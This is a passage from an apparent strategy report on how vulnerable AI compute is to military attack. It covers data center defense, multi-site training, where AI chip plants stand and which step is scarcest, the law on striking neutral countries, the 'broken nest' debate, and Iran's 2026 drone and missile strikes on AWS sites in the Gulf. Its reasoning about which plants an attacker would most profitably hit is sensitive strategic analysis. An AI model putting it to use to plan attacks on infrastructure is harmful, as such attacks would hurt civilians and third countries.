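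Air defense depends on governments, since companies do not normally operate missile batteries. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes spending at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defenses for American AI data centers by 2030. That is about 5% of the price of a single one-gigawatt site, and divided among dozens of campuses it would not buy much protection against a major power. A government could instead move existing air defenses to the data centers within weeks or months, but that would leave something else uncovered. Ten huge campuses are easier to surround with interceptors than a hundred small ones, though they are also easier to find.

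Distance may be the best protection for data centers deep inside the United States or China. Vogt and Kollars think that being within national borders protects data centers from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Each country can strike the other's interior with long-range weapons, but doing so would risk a general war.

American developers have begun to build data centers away from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommended, though for their own reasons. Vogt and Kollars report that 67% of new American facilities are going to rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

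The surest protection is a second data center. American Security Project describes designs that duplicate everything, including the AI hardware, at standby sites hundreds of miles away. This is sensible for ordinary services but very expensive for a frontier program, since a spare Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. A developer in a race would be unlikely to leave the extra chips idle. Most would use them and rely on shifting compute away from customers in an emergency. Power is also short, and American Security Project reports that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

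A program under attack also could not simply move its surviving chips into the world's roughly ten thousand conventional data centers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) points out that new AI hardware needs liquid cooling and far more electricity per cabinet, so older buildings may need major upgrades before they can house it.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer can also spread a single training run over several data centers. At each step of training, every group of chips processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, should change. The groups then pool their results and update the model before starting the next step. Inside one building, a very fast network carries this traffic, but links between cities have less capacity, so chips sit idle while they wait for results.

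Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. Each site must send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every training step. A link that carries 10 terabits per second does this in 1.6 seconds. If the calculation for each step takes 20 seconds, the wait adds 8% to the training time, though engineers can avoid some of this delay by sending results while the chips are still working.

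Over a link a hundred times slower, the transfer would take 160 seconds and the chips would be idle most of the time. The developer could let each site train alone for 100 steps between exchanges, which would bring the extra time back to 8%. But the copies of the model would diverge during those steps, so the developer would get somewhat less learning from the same computation.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across sites because much of its compute goes into the model's practice attempts at problems. Each site can generate attempts on its own and send them back as text.

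Large developers were training models across multiple data centers well before 2026. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described training the largest one this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they could work on the same training jobs. By late 2026, multi-site training was an established technique for companies that control both the data centers and the fiber between them. Outsiders can't easily tell how evenly the newest runs are spread across sites, or how well a run would survive the sudden loss of one.

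China has a public project of this kind. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network, activated in December 2025, that connects 40 cities and is claimed to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and we don't know what size of model the 98% refers to, so we cannot conclude that China could train a frontier model this way.

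Spreading a training run across several sites limits the delay from losing one. Suppose a 60-day run uses five equal sites and a strike destroys one on day 30. If the other four have a recent copy of the model and can regroup, they finish the remaining work in 37.5 days, about a week late. If the software cannot handle the loss, engineers must first rearrange the run, which might take an unprepared program days or weeks.

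Many training runs need only one site. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than about eighteen days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each of the five largest American sites has at least seven times that capacity. Horinger could complete a run of that size in just over three weeks if Huawei's chips ran as close to their rated speed as Nvidia's. To prevent such a run, an attacker would have to destroy every site of that class available to the program, and the United States has dozens. Most research compute goes to experiments, which are even easier to move because each is a separate job that can run wherever chips are free.

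### American data centers in other countries

Some American compute is abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there. OpenAI's Stargate program has active or planned sites in Norway, Japan and other partner countries, and Google is building an 840 MW campus in Norway. American and Chinese companies have both invested heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Companies go abroad for cheap energy, faster permits and local investors' money. They also want to be near their users, which matters for inference but hardly at all for training.

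A state that would not bomb a data center in Texas might risk hitting an American one in a smaller country, hoping that Washington would not treat it as an attack on the United States. Iran did something similar in March 2026, when its drones struck Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. Such strikes would do limited damage to a frontier program as long as most of its compute stays in its home country, but the host country would suffer the explosions and the loss of local services.

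Hosts can't be sure of American protection either. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI infrastructure abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts it. Brookings expects that heavy dependence on foreign training sites could lead to new American commitments to defend them. Those commitments would reassure hosts but could draw the United States into a regional war over a data center. That dependence would also give hosts leverage, since moving a large site is slow and expensive.

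Brookings suggests deciding country by country which kinds of work may go abroad. Keeping frontier training at home and sending only inference overseas would protect the American program, but it might protect the host country less, because an attacker can't easily tell from outside whether a data center is used for training or inference, and may want to hurt its American owner either way.

If Chinese developers really use a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, American strikes confined to China would miss perhaps a fifth or a quarter of their computing power. Bombing the foreign data centers would mean attacking countries that are not party to the dispute, some of them American partners. It would be easier for Washington to try to forbid the rentals, because much of this capacity depends on American chips or American cloud companies.

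## The plants that make AI chips, and the countries they stand in

An AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and only a few companies can supply each at the level frontier developers want. Their plants are huge, expensive and well known, so they are easier to count than data centers.

### Counting the plants behind American AI chips

TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists nine fabs that work with 12-inch wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Six are in Taiwan, with one each in Arizona, Japan and China. Most have little to do with frontier AI, because AI processors are made with the newest few generations of chip technology. Chipmakers name these generations in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm-class process, and its successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Three of the fabs in Taiwan and the one in Arizona use processes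 that are about this advanced or more so.

A site can contain several factories, which TSMC calls phases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, one site in Taiwan has eight phases, four for the 5 nm generation and four for 3 nm, and holds much of TSMC's capacity for both.

The HBM comes mostly from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026) reports that in July every stack in production came from SK Hynix and Samsung plants there, or from Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. Micron is an American company, but no plant in the United States made or packaged HBM. Together, the three companies have about six main memory campuses, and they do some of the stacking at smaller plants.

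TSMC does all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, where it runs 11 advanced packaging plants. Even Blackwell dies made in Arizona travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan to be packaged into working chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the company's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with a plan to double it by 2028. The plants vary greatly in size, and the largest may soon have nearly a third of the total capacity.

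| Step | Makers | Main sites in late 2026 | Next sites outside Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | 3 in Taiwan, 1 in Arizona | More phases in Arizona from 2027, Japan from 2028 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 4 in South Korea, 1 in Taiwan, 1 in Japan | Indiana (packaging only), late 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 11 in Taiwan | Arizona, from 2028 |

That makes about 21 sites in four countries, whereas half of American compute is probably in 50 to 100 data centers. A chip also needs all three inputs, so production would stop if any one disappeared completely. But an attack would be harder than the low count suggests, because several of these sites are more like industrial towns than single buildings.

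TSMC is adding plants faster than ever, and about 70% of the new ones will also be in Taiwan. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had nearly 20 under construction, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the earnings call. Over the next few years it will build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026) lists 18 plants under way in May, five of them for packaging.

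### China's own chip plants

China's supply chain is smaller, uses older technology and is much harder to count. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, mostly with a 7 nm-class process about three generations behind TSMC's newest. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* (2026) ranks SMIC's Shanghai operation among the five largest fabs, but most of SMIC's output is ordinary chips for appliances, cars and phones.

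Huawei also has suppliers of its own. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would open around the end of that year and two more in 2026, but it could not establish who owned them.

Memory is the weakest part of China's AI chip supply chain. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is developing HBM but started years behind the Korean companies. Until the end of 2024, China bought the HBM it needed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls blocked such sales. At eight stacks per processor, as in Blackwell, that would be enough for about 875,000 processors. A stockpile of that size could keep Chinese AI chip production going for some time after a strike on Chinese memory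 plants.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the Chinese plants that matter for AI. SMIC's advanced lines, the plants linked to Huawei, CXMT's memory fabs and a few packaging companies probably add up to between ten and twenty sites, all in China. The American program depends on about as many sites but gets far more compute from them.

### Which step is scarcest

The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved several times. Epoch AI finds that packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging plants, and during 2025 HBM became the scarcest input. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

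The packaging shortage has eased but not ended. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the market researcher TrendForce that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging capacity would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% at the end of the year. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that packaging was still short, as were TSMC's two newest generations of logic. HBM is therefore the best single choice for the tightest step in 2026, though packaging and advanced logic are nearly as tight.

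The order matters to an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has enough memory for 100,000 processors a month, packaging for 110,000 and dies for 120,000, so it can finish 100,000. Losing a tenth of its packaging would reduce output only to 99,000, while losing a tenth of its memory would reduce it to 90,000. A limited attack would therefore do the most harm at the scarcest step. Eliminating any of the three steps entirely would stop production, and how easily the lost plants could be replaced would then matter more than which step had been scarcest.

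Logic chips used to have the most slack, because most advanced wafers went to phones and other products and could be diverted to AI. That slack is shrinking fast. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, AI took just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and is on course to take 86% in 2027. If TSMC had lost 40% of its 3 nm capacity in 2026, it could in principle have kept AI production level by using all the remaining capacity for AI chips. The same loss in 2027 would cut AI output by about 30%, even if phones and other products got no wafers.

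The diversion would still add many AI processors while it lasted. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if enough memory were available for them.

### What plants outside Taiwan could replace

If Taiwan's plants stopped in late 2026, almost no new American AI chips would ship after those already packaged. TSMC's Arizona fab could keep making Blackwell dies but would have nowhere to send them for packaging. The United States does have one large advanced packaging operation, Intel's in New Mexico, but it mainly packages Intel's own products. An AI processor designed for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, would need changes and new testing before another company could package it.

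Losing the South Korean plants would be nearly as bad. Micron, which had roughly a fifth of the HBM market in 2025, would be the only large supplier left, and it has already sold its output.

US capacity to package AI chips should improve from 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production in Arizona early that year, and in September 2026 raised its planned investment there to about $12 billion. TSMC intends to package chips in Arizona before 2029, and SK Hynix intends to package HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware concludes that the first AI processors made and packaged entirely in the United States, with memory packaged there too, will arrive around 2028 or 2029. Their memory dies would probably still come from South Korea.

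Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. If each is at least as powerful as today's TPUv7, that comes to about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the AI computing power the world added in the past year. American packaging could therefore become a substantial backup within two years, though most of the dies would probably still come from TSMC in Taiwan.

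The United States has somewhat more backup capacity for logic chips. Intel says its newest Arizona fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, roughly half of what TSMC probably expects from its 2 nm plants at the end of 2026. But engineers would have to redesign a TSMC chip for Intel's process before Intel could make it, which usually takes well over a year. TSMC also plans six logic fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, with more announced in July 2026, and puts the total investment at $265 billion.

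Domino Theory's *Advanced packaging is the latest AI bottleneck* argues that technical complexity and cultural differences make Taiwan's close-knit packaging industry hard to copy abroad. Chipmaking machines are also scarce. In early December, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, joked that customers short of wafers should complain to his equipment suppliers, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. After an attack, even well-funded replacement plants would compete for those machines with every expansion already under way.

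### Why chip plants are hard to harden

A fab has to be large. TSMC's Arizona campus covers more than 1,100 acres, more than New York's Central Park. Amkor's Arizona packaging plant will have about 93,000 square meters of clean room, roughly thirteen soccer fields. A clean room is a hall where machines constantly filter the air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Putting one underground would mean excavating space for the hall and for the equipment that supplies its air, water and chemicals.

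An advanced wafer goes through about 5,000 steps over several months, in machines that position patterns to within a few nanometers. Vibration, contamination or an unsteady power supply can spoil wafers even if the plant building is undamaged. A thicker roof would protect the machines from some direct damage but would not guarantee steady power or the regular deliveries of gases, chemicals and spare parts that production requires.

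Data center owners can protect themselves more easily than fab owners, because they can install the next year's chips somewhere safer. A fab stays where it is for decades, and its owner can protect production mainly by building another one elsewhere, which takes years.

TSMC spreads its risk across sites. It planned to have its 2 nm process running in five phases at two sites within a year, with common software so that production can move between them. Tom's Hardware notes that an earthquake or power failure at one site would leave the other working. This protects much better against accidents than against a major power, which could attack both sites at once.

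One advantage of defending chip plants against air attack is that there are fewer of them than data centers. But Taiwan is little more than 100 miles from the Chinese coast, and its armed forces would also need their interceptors to protect airfields, ports and cities. The fabs in Arizona are protected by thousands of miles of ocean and the prospect of American retaliation.

### Three attackers and their geography

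China could cut off most of America's new AI chips without attacking American territory, because even dies made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. That is an advantage for an attacker that fears a direct war with the United States. The advantage is temporary, because new plants in Arizona and Indiana will begin to reduce America's dependence on foreign suppliers in 2028.

But a strike on the plants would destroy the most valuable industry of an island that Beijing wants to govern, and would give the United States a reason to enter the conflict before any invasion began. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) summarizes a study in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies finds that China plans for a quick win. Bombing the plants first would give up the surprise that such a plan needs.

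An attack on memory-chip plants would be worse for Beijing politically, because it would mainly hit South Korea, a large trading partner that China does not claim as its territory, and perhaps Japan.

The Chinese program's Huawei processors are made in China, so the United States could attack the plants that make them without striking a third country, but it would be directly attacking a nuclear-armed state. An attack could also damage foreign-owned plants. TSMC runs a 12-inch fab in Nanjing, and Samsung and SK Hynix have memory plants in China.

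Even a completely successful attack would leave China with other sources of compute. If the rough totals for data centers are right, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the compute available to Chinese developers. Nearly all of those chips came through plants in Taiwan that also supply the United States.

A state that wanted to slow both American and Chinese AI by destroying chip plants would have to attack mainland China as well as Taiwan or South Korea. It would make enemies of the United States, China and some of the world's most important trading economies.

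Attacking only one side's chip suppliers would shift the AI race between the United States and China but not stop it. If Taiwan's plants were destroyed, American developers would still have many times more chips than China, but they would add very few, while SMIC and Huawei could keep producing. China might then catch up over several years. A third power that feared a Chinese lead would therefore have little reason to attack Taiwan's plants.

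### The law on striking a country outside the dispute

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, though China and the United States can each veto this, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Building an AI model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, under an old test that the need must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Striking a chip plant whose products will reach a data center months later does not fit that test well.

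The nearest precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A state that bombed a rival's AI infrastructure would probably make the same argument about a less familiar danger, and with less agreement about the target's purpose.

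The legal case for striking a supplier in another country is weaker still. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that supplying weapons to rebels does not in itself amount to an armed attack on the state they are fighting. Selling commercial chips is much further from an armed attack than supplying weapons is.

If the rivals were already at war, the law of neutrality would also apply. A 1907 Hague convention makes the territory of neutral states inviolable and does not require them to stop private exports of arms or other goods useful to an army. South Korea could therefore let Samsung sell memory to American companies without losing that protection. Its alliance with the United States would make real neutrality difficult, but the exports alone would not make Samsung's plants a lawful target.

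An attacker at war must also distinguish civilian property from military objectives. A factory is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. The American military interprets effective contribution more broadly than most, and includes industries that sustain a war effort. A plant that makes chips for weapons might qualify, but the case is harder if its chips also go into phones, hospitals and chatbots.

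The law on striking plants in Taiwan is less clear because most governments do not recognize it as a state. China would call its own strike there an internal matter, but many lawyers argue that the ban on force also protects a territory that has governed itself peacefully for decades. No court is likely to settle the question before a war, and Beijing would probably base its decision on considerations other than the law.

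Alliances are a stronger deterrent than the law. The United States has mutual defense treaties with South Korea, signed in 1953, and Japan, signed in 1960, and keeps tens of thousands of troops in the two countries. Under each treaty, the United States recognizes an attack on the ally as a danger to its own peace and safety and commits to act, but the treaty doesn't specify how.

Taiwan has had no such treaty since 1980. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States supplies defensive weapons and must keep the capacity to resist force against the island, but it does not promise to use that capacity. Taiwan therefore has the least certain protection of these countries, though its plants are the most important. China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea, but China's nuclear weapons protect its plants better than an ally could.

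### What the world would lose with Taiwan's plants

The best-known estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics. In February 2026 it modeled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States intervenes, and put the first-year loss at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports some of the estimated national losses: 40% for Taiwan, 23% for South Korea, 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States.

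These estimates are for a war, and the loss of the chip plants is only part of the total. Taiwan News reports that an earlier version of the model, which put the cost at $10 trillion, counted interrupted chip supplies along with disrupted shipping, sanctions, tariffs and falling financial markets. Attacking the plants without invading might avoid some of those costs, but probably not all, since other governments would respond with sanctions and shipping companies would stay away.

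In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year if a blockade cut off the supply. This estimate is closer than Bloomberg's to the loss of the plants alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rhodium's measures revenue rather than output, and one company's sales are often another's costs. Rhodium's estimate also predates most of the AI boom. Together, the two estimates suggest a cost between the high hundreds of billions and several trillion dollars a year.

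The loss would be much larger than TSMC's own sales because a missing cheap chip can delay an expensive product. TSMC's revenue for 2026 should come to about $176 billion, a sixtieth of Bloomberg's total. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter, smartphones 21% and cars 4%. Neither the phone nor the car industry has another supplier that could quickly replace TSMC for advanced chips. An attack meant to slow a few AI labs would therefore also stop the production of many phones and some cars.

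China would also suffer heavily. Its 11% loss in Bloomberg's scenario is proportionally larger than America's, but the American economy is about 50% larger, so each country would lose roughly $2 trillion. Chinese factories need imported chips to assemble much of the world's electronics. Beijing might accept such a loss to prevent an American superintelligence, but it could hardly treat the strike as a limited move in a technology race.

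An attack on China's own plants would cost the rest of the world less, mainly because fewer foreign companies depend on SMIC's most advanced chips. The cost would still be substantial if the attack also stopped production of SMIC's ordinary chips, which go into household goods and cars sold around the world.

### The "broken nest" debate

The most developed public debate about destroying chip plants concerns a proposal to threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades Taiwan. McKinney and Harris (2021) made the proposal in *Broken Nest* because they wanted to deter China without threatening a war between great powers, and doubted that the United States could be sure of defending the island.

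An automatic mechanism might carry out the threat, and Chinese industry would then lose its most important supplier just as China won. The United States and its allies would also impose sanctions and help Taiwan's chip engineers leave. The strategy aimed to convince Chinese leaders that an invasion would bring "a peace more injurious than the status quo", according to a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy* (2022).

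The plan is attractive because China might doubt that an American president would go to war for Taiwan, but could not so easily dismiss a threat that required no American troops. McKinney and Harris also hoped that the threat would deter China, so that the plants would never have to be destroyed.

The threat is hard to believe because Taiwan's government would have to ruin its own people's livelihood to punish an invader that had already won. An automatic mechanism would remove that decision, but it could go off by mistake or during a smaller crisis.

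In The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, critics argue that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defense, because its missiles need advanced chips. This objection is fairly weak for a short war, which Taiwan would fight with the missiles it already had, but stronger if the fighting lasts for years. The critics also call TSMC a "silicon shield", because other countries have a reason to protect Taiwan as long as they need its chips. The critics would rather threaten China with a chip embargo, which could have much the same effect and leave the plants standing.

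Others questioned the premise. The US Army War College's *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2* notes that the analyst Eric Chan disagreed with much of the article soon after it appeared, and introduces a further response by the China specialist Roger Cliff. Chips may have little to do with Beijing's motives. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a government willing to accept a war with the United States might also accept the loss of a supplier.

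Destroying the plants might also be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. If he was right, China could not capture a working chip industry even if the plants were left intact, and threatening to blow them up would add little deterrence.

The AI race has changed what each country stands to lose since 2021. American export controls already bar the legal sale of TSMC's best AI processors to China, so Beijing has less AI compute to lose than it would have had then, while the United States has far more. Carrying out the "broken nest" threat today would cut off most new chips to American developers and leave Huawei's suppliers running. Washington would have to weigh that before endorsing the plan, at least until the packaging plants in Arizona are working.

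## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Some of the first strikes hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, this was probably the first deliberate wartime air attack on data centers. The strikes give some evidence of how long such sites stay down and whom the outages affect.

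### From the first strikes to September

AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones, with separate buildings that can take over from one another. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones of a region all lie within 60 miles of each other so they can exchange data almost instantly. This design protects customers well against a fire or a power failure, but much less against an attacker who can reach every zone.

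On March 1, AWS told customers in the United Arab Emirates that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire". About 60 AWS services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next morning, a zone in Bahrain lost power. Late on March 2, AWS blamed the disruption on drones that had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and another that had come down close to a third site, in Bahrain.

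AWS at first underestimated how long repairs in Bahrain would take. A copy of its status log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that it expected them to take "many hours", then "at least a day". By the third day it had stopped giving an estimate.

| 2026 | Attacks | Emirates region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–3 | Drones hit two sites in the Emirates and land near one in Bahrain | Two of three zones badly impaired | One zone without power |
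| Late March to early April | Further strikes on Bahrain | Unreliable | Second zone fails, whole region offline |
| April 30 | | Amazon expects repairs to take several months | Same forecast |
| July | Iran says its missiles hit Bahrain again; satellite images show damage at two sites | Still disrupted | Already offline |
| September 15 | | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone | Amazon gives up on data held only in this region |

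The strike at the start of April came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies by name, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. At the end of April, Amazon said restoring both regions would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), and the company stopped billing customers there.

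A truce in June soon collapsed, and in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an AWS site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes an analysis of independent European satellite images, which confirm damage at two sites but are too coarse to show how much. Iranian news agencies, which are on the attacker's side, released sharper pictures of heavy damage.

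The strikes damaged the data centers' structures and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Cooling systems also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Amazon has not published the number of servers it lost.

The outage spread beyond the zones the drones had damaged, because some functions in the Emirates' one intact zone depended on the other two. Engineers could restore some service with software before the buildings were repaired. By March 3, customers in the Emirates could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files had to wait for repairs, according to IsDown's status log (2026).

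For months, nobody outside Amazon could tell whether the older files were permanently lost or just inaccessible. On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Work on the other two Emirati zones continues. Amazon will say more about Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

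InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spread over several zones and exceeded what Amazon's backup arrangements could withstand. A customer who had followed the usual advice and kept copies in more than one zone could still have lost all of them.

By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to Amazon's statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The company did not say how many had not.

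### Iran's claim that the sites served the US military

Iran's Fars News Agency said the March attack on Bahrain was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In July a spokesperson for the Guards called the targets "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

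Some of this is true of Amazon as a company. The US military runs part of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. According to Kahn, several news organizations reported that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. The Pentagon's cloud program also relies on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and taxi apps.

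But nobody has shown publicly that any of this work ran in Bahrain or the Emirates. AWS has dozens of regions, and a military customer can choose among them. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and the US military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Read literally, the Fars statement also suggests that Iran did not yet know the data centers' role, since it still had to "identify" it.

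The military explanation fits the July attack worst. The Bahrain region had been offline for about three months by then, so there was probably no military computing left there to interrupt. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that the Guards also gave another reason, retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction in Iran.

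Military use may have influenced Iran's choice of Amazon, but the public evidence does not show that these buildings were military objectives. A contract between the owner and the Pentagon does not show what a site contributes to military action or what the attacker would gain by destroying it. The same problem would arise with almost any large cloud data center in the United States or China, because outsiders can rarely see whose work it is running.

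### Banks, payments and a taxi app

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, names the main civilian casualties of the March outage:

- three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank)
- the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan
- Careem, an app that millions of people in the Emirates use for taxis and food delivery.

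Business software failed too. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other companies, warned in its *AWS* incident report that customers might be unable to sign in or search their records. It initially said that restoring power might take a day or more.

Christian does not say how long each bank or app was down. The outages must have varied greatly in length, because they depended on what each company had prepared. A firm with a working copy in Europe could switch over quickly, while one with its only copy in the wrong zone never got its data back.

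Gulf rules require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, so some organizations could not legally use backups abroad that were technically available to them. Christian describes these customers as stuck waiting for the local region to recover, because they could not lawfully move to a working one. The rules were meant to protect people's data, but they made it more fragile in a war. Governments may now allow copies abroad, though that would give up some of the control the rules were meant to provide.

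Accounts disagree on the scale of the disruption. Christian describes it as regional and global, while Chan reported on March 3 that the effects were localized and limited. Chan's description fits the known cases better, since all the banks and apps Christian lists serve the Gulf. The local effect may still be larger than the public record suggests. The German broadcaster DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the impact of Iranian drone strikes.

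### An American owner and Gulf victims

Amazon lost buildings and equipment, but the loss hardly shows in its results. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with one Gulf region offline and the other unreliable, and Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. The outages disrupted life in the Gulf, where people could not make payments or order taxis. The damaged property was not purely American either, since Bahrain's main telecom operator, Batelco, runs one of the two sites damaged in July, according to ICT Business.

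This would be a poor trade for an attacker that only wanted to weaken an American company, but Iran apparently had another aim. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Tehran makes such threats so that Gulf governments and company executives will press President Trump over the risk to their investments (quoted in The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026). If he is right, the harm to third countries was part of the purpose, so the data centers' location made them more attractive targets rather than less.

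It is unclear whether the pressure has worked. In October Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the United States had accepted some of the seven conditions under discussion in talks to end the war, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). The attacks on data centers were a small part of the war, so they may have had little to do with any US concessions. The war did hurt the countries hosting the data centers. Daniel Benaim, a former US official for the Arabian Peninsula, called it an "economic earthquake" for states that had long sold themselves as safe havens.

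The United States was already bombing Iran, so it did not have to decide whether to go to war over drone strikes in Bahrain. The strikes therefore do not show how it would react if a rival attacked an American data center abroad in peacetime. China would face that uncertainty if it struck American AI sites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

### How far a cloud outage resembles a blow to frontier AI

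The damaged sites were general cloud data centers in regions that AWS opened in 2019 and 2022 to serve local businesses and governments. Nobody has reported that the strikes stopped a frontier training run, or that a leading developer kept much of its compute there. The strikes therefore can't be used to measure how long such an attack would delay an AI program.

The length of the outage is also a poor guide to repair time. Iran kept attacking, and Tom's Hardware noted in the spring that renewed fighting would make repairs risky and that chip shortages could delay replacement parts. Most customers had already moved away, so Amazon had less reason to hurry. A frontier developer in a race would try harder to repair the site quickly, but it would need scarcer parts. The outage of more than six months is best read as an example of what can happen to a site that stays within the attacker's reach.

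Losing data would probably matter less to an AI developer than it did to Amazon's customers. A careful developer can copy a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, to another continent in minutes or hours. A bank's full records are much harder to keep synchronized across borders, even where the law allows it.

Losing compute would matter more. Amazon's customers recovered because other regions had room on the ordinary servers that business software uses. AI chips are far scarcer. Justin Copie, head of the AWS partner company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how little capacity there is for AI. A developer that lost its chips would have to take compute from its own customers or outbid other companies for it.

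### The revised Emirati campus and Iran's October threats

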